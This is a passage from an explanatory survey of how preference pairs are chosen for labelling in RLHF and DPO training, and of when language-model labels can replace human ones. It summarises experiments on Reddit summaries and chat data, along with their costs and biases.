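A label on one pair affects the model's predictions for other pairs because the model scores every summary with the same weights. Suppose a preference model has only two weights, one for coverage and one for accuracy. If a labeller compares two summaries that differ in coverage, the choice is evidence about the coverage weight, which helps determine the score of every other summary.

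Statisticians measure this evidence as Fisher information. For a single weight, with the other one known, the formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* becomes

$$\text{information} = p(1-p)\,d^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the labeller prefers the first summary and $d$ is how much the two summaries differ on the feature. The table assumes that both weights are 1.

| Pair | Difference in coverage | Difference in accuracy | $p$ | Information about the coverage weight |
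|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical summaries | 0.1 | −0.1 | 50% | 0.0025 |
| One covers more, the other is more accurate | 2 | −2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| One is better on both | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.07 |

Two of these pairs are ties, but a label on the pair that sets coverage against accuracy provides 400 times as much information as a label on the pair whose members are nearly identical. Selecting pairs only by how close their predictions are to 50% would not distinguish between the two.

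Labels can also be redundant. A hundred pairs that all trade coverage against accuracy would teach the model a lot about that trade-off but nothing about clarity. Methods based on optimal experimental design avoid this by scoring a whole batch of pairs together. They often rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and researchers do not yet fully know how accurate that approximation is for deep networks. Random selection gives some variety without any calculation, which helps explain why it is hard to beat.

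### The test on Reddit summaries

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested active selection on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Every pair already had a human label, which they hid until a selection rule chose that pair. At each step they drew 16 pairs at random and used the rule to pick one. They stopped at 4,096 labels, after drawing about 65,500 pairs.

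The main reward model had 417 million parameters. To estimate its uncertainty, the researchers trained an ensemble, a set of copies that started from the same pretrained language model but had different random final layers. Each copy also ignored a random half of the labels. They compared three rules with random selection:

- Uncertainty sampling picked the pair with a prediction closest to 50%.
- The variance rule picked the pair on which the copies' predictions differed most.
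- Thompson sampling chose one copy at random and picked the pair to which that copy gave the highest reward.

If five copies of the model all predict 50% for one pair, but 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for another, the average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so uncertainty sampling treats them alike. The variance rule picks the second pair, because the spread in its predictions suggests that more labels would help.

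None of the rules did significantly better than random selection in tests on either Reddit or news summaries. Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because people agree much more on some Reddit pairs than on others. The pairs with the least certain predictions were often ones whose labels were close to random.

The variance rule should have avoided this problem, so the researchers checked whether the ensemble's disagreement predicted its errors. They trained a separate model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities. Training ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities let them calculate the exact error on each pair. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 copies and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

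The copies were probably too alike, because they all started from one pretrained model. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used a similar rule for simulated robots and Atari games, and it reduced the number of labels needed in about three-quarters of the tasks. Most earlier successes with ensembles came from models trained from scratch, which differ more. Starting from a pretrained model saves many labels but makes it harder to identify which further labels would be useful.

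The test may understate what active selection can do. The rules could only choose from existing pairs, and a system that wrote new summaries might produce more informative pairs. Random selection may also be unusually strong on a task as narrow as summarising posts. Finally, a model of this size trained on the full dataset matched the labellers on only 62% of test pairs, so even a very good rule might have raised accuracy by only a few points.

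### Choosing close pairs

Most later tests use general chat requests and train a text generator directly with DPO, without a separate reward model. The generator still provides a kind of score, based on how much training has changed the probability of each response. For responses $a$ and $b$, the difference between their scores is

$$\text{margin} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right]$$

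where $\pi_0$ is the probability before preference training, $\pi$ is the current probability and $\beta$ is a constant. If training has doubled the probability of $a$ and halved that of $b$, the margin is $\beta\log 4$, or about $1.4\beta$. A margin near zero means that training has not taught the generator to favour either response.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, used margins to decide which pairs to label. They had an 8-billion-parameter model with some preference training write eight responses to each of 20,000 requests, giving 28 possible pairs per request. They compared labelling the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest margin and a random pair for each request, using the same number of labels each time. They measured how often the trained generator's responses beat GPT-4's.

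Pairs with the smallest margins gave the best results, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest margins. The pattern was similar when the researchers ranked pairs across all the requests. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the widest margins to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate. Over several rounds of labelling, small-margin pairs kept improving the generator, while random pairs improved it little or not at all. Using more of the label budget in early rounds than in later ones also gave better results.

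The reward model PairRM supplied all the labels, which limits what this test shows about people. The small-margin labels corrected the generator more often, since the generator's own scores predicted PairRM's choice only 54% to 55% of the time on those pairs, compared with 61% to 63% on the large-margin pairs. But PairRM is a fixed model, so even its choices between similar responses follow patterns that another model can learn. Yang and colleagues chose a reward model partly because human labels might be inconsistent between batches, so their test left out much of the noise that makes labels on close pairs poor value for money.

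### Choosing wide gaps

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, took the opposite approach and looked for pairs with a large difference in quality. Thirty language models each answered every request, which gave 435 possible pairs for each one. A small ensemble on top of a frozen language model estimated each response's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. The researchers proposed two ways to choose a pair.

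Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws two random sets of scores that fit the current estimates. It pairs the highest-scoring response in one set with the lowest-scoring response in the other. Because the draws are random, it doesn't always compare the same apparent best and worst responses.

DELTAUCB calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic score for each response by adding a multiple of its uncertainty to its estimated score and subtracting the same amount from it. It picks the pair with the largest gap between one response's optimistic score and the other's pessimistic score. The table shows this for three responses, using a multiple of 1.

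| Response | Estimated score | Uncertainty | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

C has the lowest estimate, but DELTAUCB compares A with B because their gap could be as large as 2.7, while the gap between A and C could be at most 2.3. The rule therefore favours both wide gaps and uncertain responses.

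The researchers kept the requests and the starting model fixed and changed only the selection rule. A large language model labelled the pairs by scoring responses on four qualities. The table shows improvements over the starting model for a generator trained with DPO and for a separate reward model. The generator's improvement is averaged over four benchmarks, and the reward model's is measured on RewardBench 2. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for generators and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

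| How the pair was chosen | Generator | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that may be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One small and one large Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DELTAUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Both kinds of model performed worse here when trained on pairs of responses that might each be the best than when trained on random pairs. Choosing pairs this way found good responses, which suits a user who wants one good answer, but two good responses give a generator little contrast to learn from.

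The reduction in labels depended on whether the researchers were training generators or reward models. Generators trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules did better than generators trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs, roughly a third fewer, to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection. Random selection also worked much better for reward models than for generators, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that reward models need variety more than wide gaps.

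The pairs from two Qwen models support this explanation. They needed no labels because the researchers assumed that the larger model's response was better. Training on these pairs produced the best generator but by far the worst reward model. A reward model trained on them may learn to recognise the larger model's style, which would not help it rank responses from other models.

The method saves only on labels. Generating 30 responses per request takes a lot of computing, so the method makes most sense when labels are the main expense.

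### A test with little gain over random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a different rule, modelled on one that William Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024. The rule first keeps the requests for which the generator's responses are least predictable, then selects the pairs with the widest margins for labelling. Four generators with up to 7 billion parameters trained on their own new responses, which reward models or GPT-5 models labelled. The requests tested harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following.

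The rule had no consistent advantage. The table shows how often the trained generators beat their starting versions on harmlessness, according to two of the stronger judges. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Judge | Generator | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
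| Skywork | Llama 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork | Qwen 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork | Gemma 2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |

Active selection preserved general ability slightly better than random selection when GPT-5-mini was the judge, so random selection was not better on every measure.

Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra time matters most when a model supplies cheap labels. At an assumed processor price of $3 an hour, it costs about $0.14, much less than the $0.67 assumed earlier for one human comparison of Reddit summaries. A rule that saved even one human label per cycle would therefore reduce the total cost, but there was no evidence that this one did.

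Active selection did make training more stable in some cases. When Gemma 2B trained on random pairs under two other judges, Beaver and DeBERTa, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 and 12 percentage points respectively. The results varied widely between runs, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average change was less than half a point. Llama 3B showed a similar pattern under DeBERTa, a deliberately weak judge.

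The judges were part of the problem. In one example, Gemma 2B ended up giving empty responses to all 16 test requests, yet its win rate was above 70% with Beaver as the judge. With Skywork or GPT-5-mini as the judge, neither way of choosing pairs caused such a collapse, so a better judge may be a more direct remedy than active selection. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so their result does not rule out better ones.

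### Are near-ties worth labelling?

The case for near-ties is strongest when the aim is to predict the better candidate in every pair. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from a range of plausible values for the utility gap in each pair. If the whole range lies above zero, the better candidate is already known, however wide the range is. Their practical rule therefore picks the pair with the highest value of

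$$\text{half the width of the range} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A rule that picks the widest range would choose pair A, although its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would choose pair B, which is probably a near-tie. Zhao and Jun's rule would choose pair C, because the gap could still be large in either direction. Their rule prioritises near-ties only while the better candidate is still unclear, and subtracts less for a small estimated gap than for a large one.

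They show how much this can save with an extreme example, in which 99 of 100 pairs have a gap of 1, the other has a gap of 0.1, and a label on one pair gives no information about the others. A rule that reduces the uncertainty on every pair equally needs about $100/0.1^2$, or 10,000 labels. Their rule needs about $100+1/0.1^2$, or 200, because it stops labelling the easy pairs early. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic terms, so only the difference in scale is meaningful.

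In the theory, a mistake on a near-tie counts as much as a mistake on an obvious pair. This is too strict for most uses of a preference model, because showing a reader the slightly worse of two almost equally good summaries does little harm.

Near-ties also take many human labels to settle. At a utility gap of 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people pick the better candidate 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from an even split, using a 95% margin of error, would take about 1,500 labels, compared with about 14 at a gap of 1. A preference model can reduce the number of labels needed for each near-tie by pooling labels from similar pairs, but only if those pairs involve the same trade-off. The Reddit data give little reason to concentrate on disputed pairs, since Gooding and Mansoor's low-agreement training set produced the least accurate reward model.

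Zhao and Jun also tested their rule on Anthropic's dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. They froze a Gemma language model and trained only a final layer that turned its representation of each text into a score. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, their rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other methods. An experimental-design method did well with few labels but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling was less accurate at first but caught up. Their rule combines these two methods' criteria.

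The resulting reward models were also better at picking one of eight new responses, as scored by two larger reward models. Some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The preference for wide gaps in *ActiveUltraFeedback* doesn't directly contradict this result. A generator trained with DPO benefits from a clear contrast between a good and a bad response, even if the better one was easy to identify, whereas a preference model has to learn where people's choices change from one candidate to the other. DELTAUCB also selects for uncertainty, so it doesn't simply choose obvious pairs.

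### Choosing the labeller as well as the pair

A difficult pair is more useful in the hands of a careful labeller. One common model gives each labeller $j$ a reliability $\beta_j$, which multiplies the utility gap:

$$P_j(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(\beta_j(u_a-u_b)\big)$$

Doubling $\beta$ therefore has the same effect on a labeller's choices as doubling the gap. If each labeller's reliability is known, the Fisher information in a label becomes $\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)\,d^2$. The table sets $d$ to 1.

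| Utility gap | Labeller with $\beta=1$ | Labeller with $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

On an exact tie, one label from the more reliable labeller is worth four from the other. At a gap of 2, it is worth slightly less than one from the other, because the more reliable labeller's choice is almost certain in advance and gives little information about the size of the gap. If the more reliable labeller earned $50 an hour and the other $20, and both took the same time, the more reliable one would be better value on the tie but not at gaps of 1 or 2.

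Teacher-selection methods use this idea to decide whom to ask. But a person may be reliable on cooking questions and unreliable on legal ones, so a single $\beta$ for each person can be misleading. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method by Pangpang Liu and colleagues that lets reliability vary with the type of request and chooses the pair and the labeller together.

These methods help only when a project has enough labellers to choose from. Like Crowd-BT, they can also classify a labeller with unusual taste as careless, and they would then send that labeller fewer pairs.

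### Why the results conflict

The tests differ in several ways at once, so they cannot show how much each difference matters.

| Test | Texts | Source of labels | Pairs favoured | Result against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Summaries | People | Uncertain or disputed by the ensemble | No clear gain |
| Yang and colleagues | Chat | Reward model | Small margins | Better |
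| Melikidze and colleagues | Chat | Language model | Wide possible gaps | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | Chat | Reward and language models | Wide margins | No consistent gain |
| Zhao and Jun | Chat | People | Better candidate still unclear | Better |

The pool of pairs limits what selection can achieve. A rule choosing from 435 pairs from 30 different models is more likely to find useful pairs than one choosing from 16 random pairs of existing summaries. But the pool only partly explains whether selection helps, because Yang and colleagues found a gain with only eight responses from a single generator.

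The quality of the uncertainty estimates probably also matters. Gleave and Irving retrained whole networks and got estimates that were only weakly related to the actual errors. Zhao and Jun trained only a final layer, for which uncertainty is much easier to calculate, and Melikidze and colleagues also kept the main network frozen. By contrast, the margins used by Yang and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues don't measure how much evidence supports them.

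Oh and colleagues suggest that selection improves strong pretrained models only a little, because these models already learn most of what they need from random responses. This may be true in their tests, but it doesn't fit other results well. Yang and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues both found gains from selection with 8-billion-parameter models, which are larger than any generator Oh and colleagues trained.

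Labels from a model also make active selection look better or worse than it would with labels from people. Near-ties are more useful when the judge is consistent, and a generator can score well by learning a flawed judge's mistakes. Only two of these five tests used labels from people, and only one of those two used summaries. None of the five used forum answers. Forum answers come from many authors and vary widely in quality, so active selection might help more with them than with summaries by similar models, but this is a guess.

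### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Gleave and Irving estimated from their results that an ensemble might need thousands of reward models to measure uncertainty adequately. Training that many large models would cost far more than most projects could save on labels. A full statistical description of the uncertainty is no easier, because it needs a number for every pair of parameters, or about $1.7\times10^{17}$ numbers for a model with 417 million parameters.

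Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the problem by tracking uncertainty in only a few directions. They first train a reward model briefly, record how its parameters change, and find the main directions of change. They usually keep 200 directions, so the uncertainty fits in a table of only 40,000 numbers. After each new label, an extended Kalman filter updates the estimate and its uncertainty without revisiting the old labels. The researchers can then sample as many versions of the reward model as they need and look for pairs on which those versions disagree.

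The tests used 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, with 60 comparisons per task. A program generated the labels from known rewards. The method learned from the labels at least as efficiently as four alternatives and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble. Of three rules for choosing which comparisons to label (acquisition functions), only information gain made active selection at least as good as random selection for all five methods.

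This is still far from a reward model for summaries. The main tests used small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for very large reward models. The sampled versions also stay close to a single trained network, so they may be too similar to each other, as the copies in the Reddit test were. The method assumes a single labeller with one set of preferences, and when Zhou and Biyik tried labels from a crowd, neither their method nor the alternatives predicted those labels well.

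## When can a language model supply the label instead of a person?

A language model can replace people for many comparisons of short summaries, because the text contains most of what a labeller needs to know. In the first large test, people liked summarisers trained on model labels about as much as those trained on human labels. Model labels are less dependable when the model can't detect the error that separates two candidates, or when the better candidate depends on what a particular reader needs. There is very little evidence about model labels for forum answers. Projects that use model labels also need some human labels, at least to measure how often the model is wrong.

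### Model labels for Reddit summaries

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, repeated the Reddit summarisation experiment with labels from a language model, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They used OpenAI's published pairs, which already had human labels. PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model, labelled each pair in three steps:

1. The model received the post, both summaries and a description of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It wrote an explanation of which summary was better.
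2. The researchers added the explanation to the prompt and read off the probabilities that the model would answer "1" or "2".
3. They repeated both steps with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the probabilities.

The result is a soft label, such as 60% for one summary and 40% for the other. The model's explanations were not always right. One post was about a girlfriend who had yet to start college, and a clumsy summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation". The model misread this as a claim that she had graduated and marked the summary down.

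With this prompt, the model chose the same summary as the human labeller on 78.0% of pairs. Agreement was 76.1% with a plain request to pick the better summary. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions, without asking for an explanation, lowered agreement to 69.8%.

Lee and colleagues compare the model's 78% agreement with human labels to the 73% to 77% agreement between people in the original project. The comparison favours the model, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, while the figures for people included harder pairs.

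Comparing summarisers trained on each kind of label provides better evidence. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on the language model's labels and another on the human labels, then used each to train a summariser. People ranked summaries from both alongside those from the starting model, which had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries. The trained summarisers wrote longer summaries than the starting model, so the researchers also estimated the win rates at equal length.

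| Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on model labels, against the starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Trained on human labels, against the starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Trained on model labels, against trained on human labels | 50% | 47% |

The unadjusted results for the two kinds of label did not differ significantly. The researchers noticed that the summariser trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the poster's age, while the one trained on model labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When people rated 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, neither difference was statistically significant.

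Lee and colleagues estimated that a model label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The model figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices for reading the prompt and writing an explanation twice. The human figure uses Google Cloud's price for human labelling, about $0.11 per 50 words, and happens to equal the $0.67 assumed earlier. At these prices, labelling all 64,832 published Reddit comparisons would cost about $3,900 with a model and $43,400 with people. Neither figure includes training labellers or developing the prompt.

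The researchers also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose labels come from Reddit votes. After they corrected for length, neither the original labels nor the model-generated ones produced a meaningful improvement over the starting model, so the experiment can't show whether a model can replace people in judging forum answers.

### Order and length

Language models often favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this by counting how often a model picked the same position after they swapped the summaries.

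| Labelling model | Agreement with people | Same position picked both times |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 62.7% | 56% |

When the largest model repeated a position, it was nearly always the first. The two smaller models nearly always repeated the second.

Averaging the model's probabilities over the two orders removes much of this bias. Suppose a model gives summary $a$ a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The model picks the first summary both times, so a label from only one order would depend on which order was used. The average of 57.5% slightly favours $a$.

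Even the smallest labeller was useful for training. People preferred the summariser trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, or 59% after adjustment for length. The adjusted figure was the same for the largest labeller. Many of the smallest labeller's errors were probably inconsistent enough to cancel out in training. However, people preferred the summariser trained with the 78.0% agreement prompt to the one trained with the 76.1% prompt 59% of the time, or about 55% at equal length. The agreement rate alone is therefore a poor guide to a labeller's usefulness.

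Swapping the order of the summaries does not correct a preference for longer ones, because the longer summary stays longer in either position. Summaries averaged 164 characters from the summariser trained on model labels, 161 from the one trained on human labels and 132 from the starting model. Both kinds of label led to almost the same increase, so in this experiment replacing people with a model neither caused the length problem nor solved it.

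### Sending likely mistakes to people

Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both human and model labels, but the resulting summariser did no better than one trained with human labels alone. More targeted schemes have people label the pairs that the model is likely to get wrong. If a model mislabels 20% of pairs, 1,000 human labels correct about 200 mistakes on randomly chosen pairs, but about 500 on a group of pairs where half the model's labels are wrong.

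Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to find such pairs. On the Reddit data, the procedure had five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair in a random quarter of the dataset.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. For each pair, the researchers subtract the reward model's score for the rejected summary from its score for the one GPT-4o chose. They sort the pairs by this gap.
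4. People label some of the pairs near the bottom, and the reward model trains again on their labels and the most trustworthy of GPT-4o's. Each human label counts four times.
5. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

The gap is informative because the reward model has to fit all the labels with the same weights. Suppose GPT-4o usually picks the more accurate summary but picks the less accurate one in a particular pair. The reward model may still score the accurate summary higher, which makes the gap for that pair negative.

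| Gap in favour of GPT-4o's choice | Treatment |
|---|---|
| +3.0 | Keep the label |
| +0.3 | Leave the pair out of the next round of training |
| −0.5 | Ask a person |
| −3.2 | Reverse the label without asking anyone |

The researchers set the boundaries where the sorted gaps change sharply, and left out fewer of the doubtful pairs in later rounds.

GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels on 78.8% of test pairs. With human labels on 7% of the dataset (about 6,500 of 93,000), the reward model reached 88.0%. At the prices Lee and colleagues used, those human labels plus GPT-4o's labels for a quarter of the data would cost about $5,800, compared with $62,000 for labelling everything by hand.

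Xu and colleagues then trained summarisers on the different sets of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each one's summaries better than those of a starting model that had not been trained on preferences.

| Labels used for training | GPT-4o as labeller | GPT-4o mini as labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| Model, with people labelling random pairs | 59.8% | 57.5% |
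| Model, with people labelling likely mistakes | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| People only | 60.2% | 60.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the lead over human labels is small, though the lead over random human labels with GPT-4o mini is clearer. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, five rounds of retraining without human labels raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 75.2%, while the full method reached 83.7%.

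However, Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for this experiment, and instead simulated them by changing the existing dataset. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed the 20% that differed from its predictions, and treated the result as the truth in every test. They reasoned that many of the original labels were mistakes, and training on the changed labels did give slightly better summaries than training on the originals, with a win rate of 60.2% against 59.4%. But the simulated answers always matched this reward model's predictions, which made them unusually easy for another reward model to learn. Real labellers would be less consistent, and some of the reversed labels may have been genuine minority preferences.

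The method can also miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always favours longer summaries, the reward model will learn to do the same. Pairs where GPT-4o wrongly chose the longer summary will then have large positive gaps, so people will rarely check them. Xu and colleagues ask users about a few of these trusted pairs, fewer than 0.1% of the data. These checks could reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task, but probably not a moderate bias.

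Another approach is to use existing labels to predict which pairs need a person. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Lester James Miranda and colleagues collected both human and model labels for about 10,000 pairs. They trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be if it were trained on a given mixture of the two, then searched for the best mixture. The chosen mixtures gave better reward models than either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The method needs many pairs with both labels before it can save any human labelling, so it suits a project that will reuse the rule for deciding which pairs go to people.

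### Giving confident labels more weight

A cheaper option is to keep all the model's labels but give the uncertain ones little weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small models, one with only 125 million parameters, on a share of the human labels and used them to label the remaining pairs. If the small model scores the two candidates $r_1$ and $r_2$, the pair's weight in training is

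$$C = 2\,\sigma(|r_1-r_2|) - 1$$

A pair with a score gap of 0.2 has a weight of 0.10, and one with a gap of 2 has a weight of 0.76. A pair with equal scores has no effect.

Afzali and colleagues report better results with human labels on 20% of the pairs than with human labels on all of them. Their main results come from chatbot conversations, though they also tested Reddit summaries, and each result came from a single run. Another reward model scored the trained generators' responses. If the small labelling model and this reward model both favour the same style, a generator that learns the style will score well whether or not people like it.

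Weighting also gives the model no new information about pairs that are difficult for it. Xu and colleagues ask people about some of those pairs, while Afzali and colleagues mostly ignore them. Ignoring them makes sense when they are near-ties, but it loses more information when judging them requires knowledge that isn't in the small model.

### Using a small checked set to filter millions of pairs

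For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues used human labels to guide a much larger automatic process. They started with public collections of chatbot responses that already had preference labels, many of them from language models. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs.

In each round, people checked some pairs under the strict rules described earlier, and the researchers tested the current reward model on them. Whenever the model made a mistake, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs. When its prediction was correct but not certain, they retrieved fewer, for example four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.

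Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs. Their prompts included similar pairs that people had checked, so a human decision about one response could guide the labels on others like it. The researchers combined each model's repeated answers, then combined the results across models.

The second stage used no further human labels. It kept labels that agreed with the trained reward models and sent some of the rest to language models to judge again. Of 40 million pairs, 26 million passed.

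In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not produce a better reward model than the small starting set. When the researchers filtered the pairs first, performance kept improving as they added more. A model trained on about 290,000 of the filtered pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

Liu and colleagues also compared ways of filtering in the first round. Filtering by language models alone improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs added 0.9 points compared with leaving those examples out.

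A further test shows that the benefit depended on how people did the checking.

| What the human checkers had | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, language models and the full rules | 3.2 points |

Results for the three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points even before checking, so the first gain may not be real, and people with no help may have been little better than language models alone. The best labels came from people working with a language model and other tools.

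### Errors that the labeller and the evaluator share

A language model can label training pairs and then judge the trained system, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers use the same set-up for both. This is convenient but can hide mistakes. If the model misses a certain kind of unsupported claim when labelling, the summariser won't learn to avoid it, and the same model will miss it again in the evaluation. Xu and colleagues used Claude to judge summarisers trained on GPT labels partly for this reason, but models from different companies can still have the same weakness.

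*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether judges overlook improvements that depend on information from users. For one set of chatbot responses, a language model planted errors in answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. It made four versions of each answer, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail, and wrote a comment explaining how to fix the error. The other set had 1,000 responses from real conversations in which users had complained about or corrected the answer.

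Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revised every response once with the feedback and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro first decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column below is limited to cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem.

| Responses and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed revision |
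|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, Qwen | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a failure to choose the fixed revision.

The planted errors do not test what users know, because the model that planted them also wrote the feedback, so its comments contained the answer. Still, being told only that something was wrong raised Gemini's success rate from 86.3% to 89.7% in a smaller test.

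The results from real conversations are closer to the claim but less reliable. The judge decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and both the success rates and the choice of cases for the last column depended on those decisions. The decisions matched a person's well on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24), so the 34% figure is uncertain. People also didn't check the pairwise verdicts, because long technical responses were too hard to compare by hand.

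The study better supports a narrower claim, that models struggle to judge problems they can't fix on their own. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen revisions in which only one had fixed a planted error. It chose the fixed revision 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, but 72.2% when it had needed feedback. Some errors may have been harder for everyone. The researchers did not train any models on the judge's choices or use summaries.

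### What one reader needs

Even a judge that catches every error may lack information about what a particular reader wants. If the question about whisky in the freezer doesn't show whether the asker wants a quick verdict or an explanation, a model's label has to rest on a guess.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback from their real conversations if it wouldn't apply to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and only later say that it should be vegan. A language model classed about 52% of the feedback as specific to the user in this way, and a human checker accepted 86% of the model's decisions in a sample. Because the study excluded this feedback, it can't show how well models handle it.

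*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 522 cases from Airbnb's customer support, using an expert's verdicts as the standard. The annotators and the model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary was true to the conversation. On that question, GPT-4o was right 93.5% of the time and the majority of three human passes was right 92.9% of the time. GPT-4o also worked about 15 times as fast. Airbnb was reporting on its own system, but the results suggest that a model can do well when it has precise questions and a source to check against.

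Support staff could also edit the summaries as they worked. Each edit created a possible preference pair, with the edited version preferred, at no extra labelling cost. Some edits reflected only one person's taste or the needs of one case, so Airbnb had a language model and human reviewers check for clear improvements before training on the pairs. The results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that the language model in this filter may reject a useful correction because it fails to detect the original mistake.

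### What a random human sample can measure

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* describes model labels as a possibly biased substitute for human ones. To measure the bias, people have to label some pairs chosen at random. The pairs that a scheme like *RLTHF* sends to people can't be used for this, because they are selected as ones the model has probably mislabelled. The model might, for example, be wrong on half of those pairs but on only a fifth of the whole dataset.

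Having people label a random sample of 400 pairs would cost about $270 at $0.67 each. If the model agreed with people on 79% of them, the margin of error would be about 4 points. The same sample can reveal particular biases. If people choose the longer summary in 55% of the pairs and the model does so in 68%, the model favours length more than they do.

Researchers can also use the sample to correct an average. Suppose a model compares two summarisers on 10,000 posts and prefers the new one 64% of the time. On a random 400 of these posts, the model prefers it 63% of the time and people 55%. The corrected estimate is

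$$64\% + (55\% - 63\%) = 56\%$$

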